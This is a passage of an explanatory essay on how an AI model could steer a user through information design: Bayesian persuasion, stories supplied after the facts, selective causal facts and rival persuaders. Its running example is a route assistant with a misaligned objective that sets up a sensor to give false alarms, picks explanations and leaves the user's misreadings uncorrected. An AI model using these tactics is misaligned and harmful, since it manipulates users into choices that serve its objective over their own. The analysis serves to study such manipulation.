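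This is a serious objection to fine measurements of value change, but a weaker one to coarse measurements. If Maya's answers range from 0.9 to 1.1 depending on the question, a drop to the assistant's 0.2 is far too large for the wording to explain. The objection also doesn't apply to beliefs, since the phrasing of a question about views doesn't change how likely the slope is to slip.

In other cases, the user has no settled view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people first judge options on each value separately, then weigh the values against each other where they can, and finally decide. Maya may know that the coast is beautiful and the motorway quick without having weighed beauty against speed. If the assistant tells her that most drivers count a scenery point as twelve seconds and she adopts that figure, she forms a preference where she had none. Strohmaier and Messerli count this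 as preference change, even though she hasn't abandoned an earlier preference. Kanwal and Tran note that the act of choosing also changes preferences most often when they start out weak or uncertain.

Without a starting weight, no one can split this change into belief and value, but the two kinds of explanation still differ. Suppose Maya can say only that a scenery point is worth between half a minute and a minute and a half. At a 10% risk of a landslip, the coast road's advantage could be anywhere from −11.5 to +13.5 minutes, so an assistant that talks her into one road has in effect narrowed her weight for her. If the engineer instead reports a 50% risk, the range is −27.5 to −2.5 minutes. The motorway is then better at every weight she might settle on, so the report shows her which road to take and leaves her free to decide later how much scenery is worth to her.

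### Four layers of preference

Kanwal and Tran also object to treating what a person wants as a single quantity. They describe four layers of preference that can pull in different directions:

- short-term wants, such as comfort or relief;
- instrumental goals, which people pursue as means to something else;
- identity, meaning lasting commitments to being a certain kind of person;
- values, which are abstract and relatively stable, such as security or achievement.

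Only the second layer neatly matches the terms used so far. A sudden wish to see the sea is a short-term want, but Maya may want the sight for its own sake, which makes the want final even if it is gone by evening. Whether a preference rests on a belief is separate from how long it lasts. An assistant that weakens such a passing wish interferes with a final preference, but it interferes less than one that changes the kind of person Maya tries to be.

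The layers help explain how Maya was affected by the remark that serious people do not drive an extra twenty minutes for a view. It seemed to directly lower the weight she gives to scenery, but it may have worked through her identity. If she wants to be a serious person, the remark may have led her to believe that such people don't make the detour, so she now prefers the motorway as a way to stay one of them. That belief is a factual claim, and probably false, so she could rebut it by thinking of a serious friend who loves the coast. If she simply enjoys the view less after hearing the remark, there is no factual claim for her to rebut.

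Although Kanwal and Tran emphasize layers, their mathematical model of a user has separate variables for beliefs and preferences, either of which may influence the other. They also propose a rule that a system should not make the beliefs behind a user's preferences less accurate. The rule covers factual error but not moral disagreement, and it would be hard to state without distinguishing beliefs from values.

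### Telling the changes apart

People seem able to use the distinction in simple cases. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe Alice, who wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude she prefers fast food. Once somebody tells her, she will switch to the bakery, although her tastes have not changed.

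The researchers turned the story into a grid game with two goals and some easily missed shortcuts. Two programs used a simulated walker's routes on three grids to infer which goal it preferred. In the hardest case, a walker who had missed the shortcuts could reach the preferred goal on only one grid. The program that assumed the walker knew about every shortcut confidently picked the wrong goal, while the one that also inferred what the walker had noticed picked the right one. The judgements of 100 people who watched the same routes were much closer to those of the second program. Their task was easier than that of someone watching Maya, because the researchers asked them directly whether the walker knew about the shortcuts.

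For a user who has already heard an explanation, a more direct check is to withdraw the factual claim. Suppose the engineer retracts the landslip report and Maya returns to her old estimate of 10%. If her weight is still 1, she goes back to the coast road. If it has fallen to 0.9, the result is −1.5 and she stays on the motorway, even though the claim that seemed to justify that choice has been withdrawn. A shift this small would not have changed her choice on a day when the coast road was certain to be open.

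Withdrawal works less well for a reminder, since the assistant can't make Maya forget her son's carsickness. It also fails if she hadn't decided before the conversation how much scenery mattered to her, because she has no earlier preference to go back to.

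## How a sender can steer a rational listener with true information

An assistant can change Maya's choice without altering her final values or telling her anything false, just by controlling how much she finds out about the coast road. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). The paper shows that a speaker can influence even a listener who reasons perfectly and knows that the speaker chose the information to influence her, and that the effect is often large.

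### The prosecutor and the judge

The theory has a sender, who chooses what information to give, and a receiver, who acts on it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. Both think the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge gets a utility of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

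The prosecutor decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds. In the theory's terms, he chooses a signal, a rule that determines which message the receiver gets in each state of the world. The judge always acquits if the prosecutor investigates nothing, and she convicts 30% of the time if his investigation always uncovers the truth.

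The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees this result puts the chance of guilt at 50% and convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

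The judge gains nothing from the evidence. She convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right in 70 cases out of 100, as often as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

### Finding the best signal on a graph

The judge's belief before the investigation is her prior, and her belief after hearing the result is her posterior. Her possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her prior. In the example, she ends up at 50% in 60 cases out of 100 and at 0% in the other 40, which averages to her prior of 30% (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The prosecutor can't raise her belief in some cases without lowering it in others. He still benefits, because she would have acquitted anyway in the cases where her belief falls.

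Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the sender can design a signal to produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, and that Bayesian reasoning puts no other limit on the sender. They also proved that the sender loses nothing by sending only recommendations, one for each action, that the receiver is always willing to follow.

These results let us solve the sender's problem using a graph of the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is flat at 0 up to a belief of 50%, then jumps to 1. If a signal leads to two possible posteriors, the sender's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between those two points on the graph. The highest average payoff the sender can get at any prior is the height of the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph. The prosecutor's envelope rises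 in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0% to 50%, then stays level. At a prior of 30%, its height is 0.6, which is the conviction rate.

A sender gains from persuasion only where the envelope lies above the graph. If the graph is concave, the sender can do no better than stay silent, and if it is convex, the sender does best by revealing everything.

### A landslip warning

With Maya's usual weight on scenery, her advantage from taking the coast road is 5 − 40p minutes, where p is the chance of a landslip, so she takes the motorway once she thinks p is at least 12.5%. Her initial estimate is 10%, so without news she takes the coast road. The assistant's objective favours the motorway whether or not there has been a landslip.

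Suppose the assistant learns about landslips from a sensor on the slope. It can choose how sensitive the sensor is, but it must pass on every warning, and Maya knows the setting. Given its own objective, its best choice is a sensor that always gives a warning when there is a landslip and gives one with probability 7/9 when there is none. In 100 trips, there are 10 landslips, all with warnings, and 90 trips without a landslip, 70 of them with warnings. The chance of a landslip after a warning is therefore 10 in 80, or 12.5%, and Maya takes the motorway whenever she gets a warning, which is on 80% of trips.

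| What Maya learns | Trips by motorway | Maya's average gain over always taking the motorway (minutes) | Assistant's average result, by its own objective (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1 | −19 |
| Whether there is a landslip | 10% | 4.5 | −13.5 |
| The assistant's best signal | 80% | 1 | −3 |

The assistant's figure is the height of the envelope at p = 10%. Compared with the motorway, the assistant's result is −15 − 40p while Maya still takes the coast road, and 0 once she switches. The envelope runs in a straight line from −15 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 12.5%, so its height at 10% is −3.

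On the 20 trips without a warning, Maya knows that the coast road is open and saves 5 minutes by taking it. This averages 1 minute per trip across all trips, the same as she would save by ignoring the sensor and always taking the coast road. Each warning leaves her indifferent between the roads, so obeying it gains her nothing. A sensor that was always accurate would have saved her another 3.5 minutes per trip.

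The calculation assumes that Maya does what suits the assistant when she is indifferent between the roads. Dropping this assumption barely changes the result. If the sensor gave false warnings on 75% of landslip-free trips instead of 78%, the risk after a warning would be 12.9%. Maya would then strictly prefer the motorway, and she would still take it on 77.5% of trips. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) prove a general version in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*. With finitely many states and actions, the sender gets the same payoff however the receiver breaks ties, as long as every action that is ever best for the receiver is sometimes the only best one. Both roads meet this condition.

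Making the assistant's objective more like Maya's may not help her at all. The assistant's best signal is the same for any weight on scenery below 0.8, because its objective still favours the motorway when the coast road is open. A developer could raise the weight from 0.2 to 0.79, closing almost three quarters of the gap to Maya's own weight of 1, and she would get the same false warnings. Above 0.8, the assistant's best signal is the full truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can even reduce how much the sender reveals.

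### Maya's values stay fixed

Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out any influence on the receiver's payoffs. The message does not change her utility function, and the sender can affect her only by changing her beliefs about the state of the world. In the route example, the signal changes p and leaves w at 1.

The theory therefore describes steering through beliefs, and can't by itself describe a change in final values. It doesn't cover the remark about serious people not driving an extra twenty minutes for a view. If that remark lowered Maya's weight to 0.9, she would switch to the motorway at any risk above 6.25%, and the assistant wouldn't need a sensor. The theory also leaves out a sender who offers a new interpretation of evidence the receiver already has.

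If desires are beliefs about what is good, the model can include values by treating the true worth of scenery as one more unknown state, and the averaging rule applies to it too. Maya might care less about scenery after some conversations, but she would have to care more after others, so that the expected weight she gives it after a conversation equals the weight she gave it before. If an assistant's users steadily came to care less about scenery, then either their initial expectations were mistaken or something other than Bayesian persuasion was influencing them.

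### Commitment to a signal

This argument assumes that the prosecutor can't hide a result he dislikes and the assistant can't invent an alarm. The assumption is called commitment, and the assistant's gain depends on it. On a trip when the sensor is quiet, a false alarm would improve the assistant's result by 15 minutes. If nothing stopped the assistant from raising one, Maya would expect an alarm on every trip and learn nothing from it, so she would take the coast road. The assistant's result, measured by its own objective, would return to −19.

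Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is often realistic. American law obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, schools fix their grading policies in advance, and medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone. The sender may even withhold results, as long as the receiver knows which signal the sender chose and can verify whatever the sender reports. Where commitment fails, the theory still gives an upper limit on what the sender could gain from any way of communicating with the same rational receiver.

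In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) interpret commitment for AI systems as fixing a model's weights and deploying it. Users then learn how it behaves from its past answers to them and to others. This interpretation is reasonable, but fixed weights only commit the system to a rule, and Maya can still be wrong about what that rule is. If she wrongly believed that the sensor never gave false alarms, and it went off on every trip, she would take the motorway every time. Her average gain would be 0, a minute less than with no assistant.

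In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2019), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested the role of commitment on 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Senders first announced a rule for their messages, then saw the ball and could secretly revise the rule. The announced rule applied with 20%, 80% or 100% probability, depending on the group.

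Senders understood what the announcement was for. In the group where it was 80% binding and senders could lie, the researchers calculated that the correlation between a perfectly rational receiver's guesses and the ball would have been 0.43 under the announced rules and 0.02 under the revised ones. So senders promised to be fairly informative, then tried to back out. Some, however, behaved as if their announcements didn't bind them at all, and the researchers call these senders commitment blind. Many receivers did not update by Bayes' rule, but they did respond to better information in the right direction.

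Later papers study senders who can keep running tests and report only the results they like. According to *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), such a sender still gets the full commitment payoff unless that payoff is both higher than the payoff from revealing everything and the receiver is unsure how many more tests the sender could run. The first condition holds for the route assistant (−3 against −13.5), so Maya's uncertainty about its other sensors could reduce its influence on her. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes conditions in which selective reporting produces the same beliefs as the original theory, because the receiver allows for the selection. One condition is that reporting nothing leads to the action the sender likes least. For the assistant, that action is Maya taking the coast road, which she does by default.

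### Wrong priors and imperfect updating

Even if Maya knows exactly how the sensor is set, the assistant can leave her worse off if her prior is wrong or she updates it incorrectly. Suppose landslips happen on 2% of trips, and the assistant knows this but Maya still thinks the figure is 10%. With the same sensor, she takes an open coast road on about 22% of trips and gains 1.1 minutes on average. Without the sensor, she would take the coast road every time and gain 4.2 minutes on average. The sensor therefore leaves her about 3 minutes a trip worse off, although by her own figures it does her no harm.

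Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, show that a sender can gain from persuasion when the sender and listener have different prior beliefs. Under the conditions they identify, this is true for almost every pair of differing priors, even when the sender would have gained nothing if the two had shared a prior.

The receiver can benefit if the sender doesn't know her prior. Kosterina studies a drug company that has to design a safety trial without knowing what the regulator believes, and plans for the least favourable case. If the assistant's warnings had to work on anyone whose prior was 6% or higher, the sensor could give false warnings on only about 45% of landslip-free trips. Maya, whose prior is 10%, would then gain about 2.5 minutes on average instead of 1.

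People also tend to update too little or too much. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) models a receiver who moves only part of the way from her prior to the belief that the evidence justifies, and proves that she still does at least as well as with no information. If Maya moves only halfway from her prior of 10%, a warning has to justify a belief of 15% to get her to 12.5%. A little stubbornness therefore forces the assistant to be more informative. It can warn her on only two thirds of trips, and her average gain rises from 1 minute to 1.67.

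Overreaction does the opposite. If evidence that should raise Maya's estimate from 10% to 11.25% raises it to 12.5%, the assistant can warn her on 89% of trips. She then gains only 0.56 minutes, less than if she had heard nothing. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends the envelope method to a large class of such mistakes and uses it to study when persuasion harms the listener.

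A sender doesn't have to know the receiver's bias in advance. Pan and colleagues describe an algorithm that starts with strong, trustworthy evidence and dilutes it in small steps until the receiver stops responding, then steps back and tries again with smaller steps. It starts with strong evidence because diluting too little hurts the sender only slightly, while diluting too much loses the receiver's compliance altogether. Its total loss, compared with a sender who knew the bias from the start, grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The algorithm needs only a record of what the receiver does, which an app can collect by tracking how its users drive.

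This knowledge can help or hurt the receiver. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a receiver who moves a fifth of the way averages 0.33 units of utility if the sender allows for her bias and nothing if the sender takes her to be a perfect Bayesian. A receiver who moves a third of the way does worse when the sender allows for her bias, averaging 0.25 instead of 0.30. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot and Langbort, 2024) considers a sender who knows only that the receiver is close to Bayesian and plans for the worst case. In that setting, the sender reveals less as the receiver's reasoning gets less reliable, which leaves the receiver worse off.

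Language models can learn to persuade in settings modelled on this theory. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for claims taken from debate websites and other collections, and scored them on how far they moved the stance of a receiver, which was also a language model. Reinforcement learning on that score brought a model with 3 billion parameters to a level comparable with much larger ones. Forty-five people reviewed 149 of the transcripts, and their ratings suggested that the simulated receivers changed their minds in sensible directions. Cheng and You did not measure whether the trained model could persuade a human.

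### What a user can gain from one misaligned system

Neither the judge nor Maya gained anything from a sender that pursued its own objective as well as it could. Yachbes and Tardos (2026) studied how far this holds with many questions in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. In their model, a user answers n yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The AI system knows all the answers, but its objective is for the user to say yes as often as possible. With one question, the model is the same as the prosecutor's case.

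They prove that a signal optimal for the system can close at most half the gap between the user's score from guessing and a perfect score. Guessing from the prior gets at least half the answers right on average, so the signal can raise the user's score to at most 1.5 times what guessing gives.

The proof starts by giving the user a point for each right answer and the system a point for each yes. Both can score on a question whose true answer is yes, but only one can when the true answer is no, because the user either says no and is right or says yes and is wrong. Their combined score can't exceed the number of questions plus the expected number whose true answer is yes, so beyond a certain point the system can score more only if the user scores less.

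The system can also guarantee itself a fairly high score. It draws a second list of answers at random from the prior, shows the user both this list and the real one, and tells her that one of them is true without saying which. The user considers the two equally likely, so she is willing to say yes to any question where at least one list has a yes. An optimal signal must do at least as well for the system, which limits how much the user can benefit.

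If the questions are independent, the user gains nothing, because the system can treat each question as a separate trial and exaggerate each one just enough. Small departures from independence allow only small gains. If the prior gives every combination of answers at least 90% of the probability it would have under independence, a user with ten questions gets at most one more right on average.

Correlated questions can help the user because one message has to cover all of them. Yachbes and Tardos construct a prior over six questions for which guessing gets 3.1 answers right on average and the system's best signal raises the average to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. One of the signal's messages leaves two lists of answers possible, and these agree on four of the six questions. The system has to reveal those four answers to keep the user saying yes on the other two. The user still answers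 yes five times out of six on average, and full disclosure would have let her get all six answers right. The maximum ratio is unknown but lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

These bounds are generous to the system in assuming that, when several signals are equally good for it, it sends the one that is best for the user, although nothing in a real system's objective favors that signal (Yachbes and Tardos).

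### Competition between misaligned systems

Maya could also ask a second assistant. Collina and colleagues show that competition between systems can give a user nearly everything that a perfectly aligned system would, even if none of them is aligned with her. The condition is that some weighted average of the systems' objectives comes close to her own utility. Formally, there must be non-negative weights w₁, …, w_k that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

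|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state of the world y. Here U₁ to U_k are the systems' utilities, u is the user's, and ε is the largest error allowed.

Their example is a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each sponsored by a drug company. Every system favours good treatment but also leans towards its sponsor's drugs. Since each drug has one maker, these leanings cancel out when averaged across the systems, leaving the doctor's own aim.

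Suppose Maya also has a second assistant, sponsored by a seaside town, that counts a scenery point as three minutes. By its objective, she should take the coast road even after a landslip, since 25 × 3 − 20 − 40 = +15. Neither assistant shares her priorities, but if the first one's objective is weighted by 5/7 and the second one's by 2/7, the average weight on scenery is (5 × 0.2 + 2 × 3)/7 = 1, the same as hers, so ε is zero.

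In a Nash equilibrium, no system can do better by changing its rule while the others keep theirs. The theorem guarantees that if a perfectly aligned system could teach the user which action is best, then in every Nash equilibrium she does at least as well as she would with that system, minus 2ε. The reason is that if either of Maya's assistants switched to telling her everything, she would get her 4.5 minutes, but in equilibrium neither assistant would gain by switching. Maya's objective is a weighted average of theirs, so she wouldn't gain either and must already be getting 4.5 minutes. The seaside town's assistant has an incentive to tell her when an alarm is false, and the first assistant has one to tell her when an alarm is real.

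That version assumes Maya consults all the systems and draws the right conclusions from their answers. Collina and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for users who sometimes pick a slightly worse option. Another result covers a user who tries every system and then sticks with the one that serves her best, which is closer to how people choose an app.

In one test of the averaging condition, a language model with one prompt stood in for the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, while up to 100 reworded versions of the prompt stood in for imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted average of these versions matched the "human" much better than any single version did. The same happened with film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion polls. These results are encouraging about whether a suitable average exists, but random rewording favors averaging because it produces errors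 in different directions.

Companies' objectives may all be wrong in the same direction. If every route app gives scenery a weight between 0.2 and 0.8, no average of those weights reaches 1, and every app favours the motorway on a clear day. Chatbots' objectives are also wrong in the same direction if their makers all train them on users' approval. A new competitor helps Maya only if its objective is right or is wrong in the opposite direction.

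## How a sender can persuade by supplying the interpretation

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender influences the receiver by controlling new evidence, such as a sensor's warnings. But many explanations tell the receiver how to interpret facts she already has, without adding new evidence, as when an estate agent says that houses in a district are expensive because of its schools. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) call this "model persuasion" in *Using Models to Persuade*. A model here specifies how likely the known facts would be in each possible state of the world. The receiver compares the sender's model with her own, adopts whichever makes the facts more likely, and then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

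### Maya's last four trips

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 30% chance that the coast road is unreliable, and would take the motorway if she put the chance above 50%. Her last four trips on the coast road were on time, on time, late and late. In her own model, a trip is late with probability 0.6 if the road is unreliable and 0.4 if it isn't. Two on-time trips and two late ones are equally likely whether or not the road is unreliable, so her estimate stays at 30%.

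The assistant has no information about the road that Maya lacks. It tells her that the road changed after her second trip. Under this interpretation, if the road is unreliable, trips were on time nine times in ten before the change and late nine times in ten after it. If the road is reliable, every trip was equally likely to be on time or late. Each of her four results therefore had a probability of 0.9 on an unreliable road and 0.5 on a reliable one.

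A model's fit is the probability it assigns to the facts, averaged over the receiver's prior beliefs. The assistant's model has a fit of 0.3 × 0.9⁴ + 0.7 × 0.5⁴ = 0.241.

| Model | Probability of the four results if the road is unreliable | Probability if it is reliable | Fit | Maya's belief that the road is unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's own | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 30% |
| The assistant's | 0.656 | 0.063 | 0.241 | 82% |

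The assistant's model fits about four times better, so Maya adopts it and takes the motorway.

Maya has overlooked that the assistant saw the results before it chose the story. Four trips can turn out in 16 ways, and the assistant could have built a model with a fit of 0.241 for any of them, although some would have sounded odd. The probabilities that any single model gives the 16 sequences must add up to 1, but the fits of these 16 tailored models add up to 16 × 0.241, or about 3.85. If Maya divided the fit by 16 to allow for this, she would get 0.015 and keep her own model. In the working paper version, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) assume that receivers make no such allowance. They point out that even social scientists struggle to correct for theories chosen after seeing the data.

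New trips are a fairer test because the assistant committed to its story before they happened. If Maya takes the coast road again and arrives on time, the assistant's model still fits better than hers (0.042 against 0.031), but her belief falls to 47%. If she is on time again on a second trip, her own model fits better and her belief falls to 16%. But by then the assistant could have a new story about a second change.

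### The trade-off between fit and movement

A sender can't make a receiver believe just anything. By Bayes' rule, Maya's new belief that the road is unreliable equals

old belief × (probability of the facts if the road is unreliable) ÷ fit

The probability in brackets is at most 1, so her new belief can't exceed her old belief divided by the fit. A story that changes her belief a lot must therefore fit less well, but still better than her own model.

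After a single late trip, her own model would have a fit of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46, so no better-fitting model could raise her belief that the road is unreliable above the limit of 0.3 ÷ 0.46, or 65%. After the four trips, her model's fit is only 0.058, so there is no longer a limit. The assistant could even make her certain that the road is unreliable by claiming that these four results were inevitable on an unreliable road and impossible on a reliable one, because that model has a higher fit of 0.3.

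When data are open to interpretation, more data can therefore make a listener easier to mislead, because any particular long sequence of results is improbable under her own model. Data with only one plausible reading make her harder to mislead. For example, if Maya saw a sign saying that the road had closed, no story about her earlier trips would matter.

The limit also depends on the listener's starting beliefs, which gives an advantage to a sender who can talk to people separately. In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, two investors consider a fund that had high returns last year, and each will buy if he thinks it's at least 50% likely to be good. Pat starts at 20% and Oscar at 40%. A broker can persuade both with separate pitches, and Pat's pitch raises his estimate to 57%. But the most favourable pitch that Oscar would accept raises Pat's estimate only to 38%, so no single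 pitch persuades them both. A chatbot doesn't have this problem because it talks to each user in private.

The theory assumes that receivers can judge stories but do not invent them. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) offers a reason why people might rely on others for stories. In the paper, a sender looks for a selection of facts that will raise a listener's belief above some level. Twenty facts allow more than a million selections, but checking any one of them takes a single calculation. Wojtowicz proves that the problem is NP-complete, which means that solutions are quick to check but, as most computer scientists believe, can be very slow to find. This is a worst-case result, and cherry-picking is often easy, but it suggests why persuasion has employed so many skilled people and why cheap AI labour could change that.

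### Stories prepared in advance

The assistant doesn't need to see Maya's results first. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies a sender who supplies several models before the facts are known, so that the facts determine which one the receiver adopts. Before an election, a politician might tell voters both that the voting system is fair and that it may be rigged. Supporters who expect the politician to win will find the first story more plausible after a victory and the second after a defeat.

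Suppose Maya is about to make one trip and still thinks it 30% likely that the road is unreliable. To keep the example simple, she has no model of her own. The assistant gives her two:

- Trips on an unreliable road are always late, and 30% of trips on a reliable one are late.
- Other drivers avoid an unreliable road, so it is empty and trips are always on time, compared with 30% on a reliable one.

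If she is late, the first model has a fit of 0.51 and the second 0.49, so she adopts the first and her belief rises to 59%. If she is on time, the fits are reversed, so she adopts the second, which also raises her belief to 59%. Either way, she takes the motorway from then on.

A Bayesian listener could not end up like this, because her possible beliefs after the trip would have to average to 30%. Aina finds that the sender still faces limits, which are loosest when the listener starts evenly divided. With two states and two possible results, the sender can lead someone who starts at 50% to any belief.

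### Possibilities the listener has ruled out

Maya drops her own model as soon as she sees one that fits better. Many people hold on to their views more firmly. *Persuasion* (Galperti, 2019) examines when a persuader should try to change such a listener's worldview rather than work within it.

An earlier version, *Hide or Surprise?* (Galperti, 2015), gives an example with a lawyer who wants the largest possible award for a client. The client's loss is $0, $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000, with probabilities of 35%, 40%, 15% and 10%. The judge thinks that only $0 and $2,000 are possible, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and awards whichever amount seems most likely. As in Kamenica and Gentzkow's court, the lawyer designs the investigation and must report its result.

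The lawyer can exploit the gap in the judge's worldview, which rules out a loss of $1,000. If an investigation shows that the loss was either $1,000 or $2,000, the judge awards $2,000, even though the lawyer knows that it was almost certainly $1,000. The lawyer can also surprise the judge with evidence that rules out both $0 and $2,000. The judge then has to abandon his theory and adopt a broader one, which allows an award of $3,000.

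The best strategy combines the two and brings in $1,800 on average. The lawyer would average $1,600 by always working within the judge's theory and $1,500 by never concealing the other possibilities. The average loss is only $1,000. An AI system could similarly leave a user's incomplete understanding uncorrected whenever the user's misreading of the evidence favours its recommendation.

### Choosing which facts to mention

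A sender can also choose which parts of the world the receiver looks at. In *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026), the sender reveals some variables, and the receiver sees exactly how they are related. The sender cannot falsify the data, and a sophisticated receiver accepts a causal story only if the data rule out every rival story about the variables she knows.

In their example, an employee is considering an MBA. People with MBAs earn more, but suppose this is only because ability and social skills lead people both to take the degree and to earn well. The business school wants the employee to believe that the degree itself raises pay, so it draws attention to a third variable, work experience. The employee can see that experience and MBAs are unrelated in the whole population but related among people with the same earnings. If high earnings led people to take MBAs, experience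 and MBAs would be related in the whole population too. The only explanation using just these three variables that fits the data is that experience and the MBA both raise earnings, so the employee accepts this false explanation.

Her mistake is not allowing for a common cause that nobody has mentioned. If her employer tells her about ability, she will still find that MBAs and earnings are related among equally able people, because of social skills. The employer has to reveal every common cause to remove the supposed link, whereas establishing it often takes no more than two well-chosen variables. However, a sender can't convince a sophisticated receiver that a causal relationship runs in the opposite direction to the real one.

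A minimal explanation can select facts in a similar way without anyone intending it. In the scenic drive example, the coast road is better for Maya by one minute. Suppose the assistant knows two things she doesn't: roadworks add 5 minutes to the coast road, and a new viewpoint adds 10 points of scenery. Its developer has prevented it from trying to change how much weight she gives to scenery.

| Facts added to Maya's model | Advantage of the coast road (minutes) | Her choice |
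|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | Coast road |
| Roadworks | −4 | Motorway |
| Viewpoint | +11 | Coast road |
| Both | +6 | Coast road |

The assistant searches for the shortest complete explanation. The roadworks are enough to make the motorway look best, so it mentions only those. The explanation is true, but she would take the coast road if she had all the assistant's information about the roads.

Requiring a monotonic explanation, which Chakraborti and colleagues designed to hold even after someone learns more facts, would reveal this. No set of facts about the roads qualifies here, because learning about the viewpoint would always make Maya prefer the coast again. When a search finds a complete factual explanation but no monotonic one, the recommendation must depend on something other than the facts. In Maya's case, it depends on the low weight the assistant gives to scenery.

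### Competing stories and the true model

Telling the listener the true model might not help. In the four-trip example, Maya would have given up her own model even if it had been the true one. When results are largely random, any particular sequence has a low probability under the true model, and a story written afterwards can easily give that sequence a higher probability.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with an investor assessing an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and next three succeeded. In fact, all five had the same chance of success, which implies a 57% chance for the next company. A persuader says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the three successes count, and the investor's estimate rises to 80%. The false model fits the record better than the true one. The probability of seeing that record is 8.3% under the false model and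 1.7% under the true one. If the investor were willing to consider any model at all, the persuader could raise the estimate to 99%.

An adviser who wants the investor to reach the correct estimate can do better with a false model than with the true one. One false model leads to the correct estimate and fits the results 29 times better than the true model does. If the adviser offers this false model, the persuader can raise the investor's estimate to at most 76%. An adviser who insists on saying that some of the results were luck gives up this advantage.

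A different problem arises when persuaders with opposite aims compete. Suppose all four of Maya's trips had been late, which under her own model should raise her belief that the road is unreliable from 30% to 68%. One assistant wants her to think the road is unreliable, and the seaside town's assistant wants her to think it is reliable. If she is open to any story, the only equilibrium leaves her at 30%, because whenever one assistant moves her belief, the other can offer a story that moves it less and therefore fits the trips better. She ends up believing that four late trips were bound to happen on any road, so she learns nothing from them. In Collina and colleagues' theory, competition helped because rival systems had reason to reveal information, but rivals who compete over interpretation can lead her to disregard information she already has.

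### An experiment with investment advice

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested these ideas with 720 people recruited online, half as investors and half as advisers. Both saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company that had changed its chief executive once. The investor estimated the chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser sent three numbers: the year of the change, and the success rates before and after it. The researchers rewarded a third of the advisers for high estimates by investors, a third for low estimates and a third for accurate ones. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

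Investors' estimates moved towards what their advisers wanted, even when both knew the adviser had no extra information. The advisers also adjusted their stories to fit the data. Those who wanted high estimates exaggerated the current success rate and understated the earlier one, typically making the new chief executive look like the cause of a recovery.

The researchers tested whether fit itself was persuasive by having some investors choose between a human adviser's message and a computer's. The computer's figure for the current success rate stayed the same, but its other two numbers either fitted the data well or were random. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's message when those numbers fitted well than when they were random.

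In one round, the computer sent investors the true model, and they still chose the human adviser's message 49% of the time. This doesn't mean that lies were as convincing as the truth, because a third of the human advisers had an incentive to be accurate, all of them had seen the computer's message first, and investors' choices were noisy.

The researchers then tried three ways of protecting investors, each with 180 new participants. They revealed the adviser's incentives, asked investors for their own estimate before showing them the advice, or hid the company's record from the adviser. Without protection, investors with biased advisers were off by an average of 15.3 percentage points. Each measure changed this by less than one point, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

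Revealing advisers' incentives did make investors more sceptical. However, about 30% of the messages from biased advisers were truthful, and investors couldn't tell which. They did better against advisers who lied, but their distrust of those who told the truth may have offset this gain.

In a last comparison, with 360 more people, one group saw only the adviser's figure for the current success rate, and the other also saw the two supporting numbers that made up the explanation. On average, the explanation did not change how closely investors followed the claim. But investors who saw an explanation that fitted the data very badly ended up about three points further from the claim than those who saw no explanation, and investors who saw one that fitted very well ended up slightly closer. Explanations thus helped investors resist poorly supported claims, but did not protect them from an adviser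 who could make a false story fit the data.

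## Evidence that explanations make people follow the system

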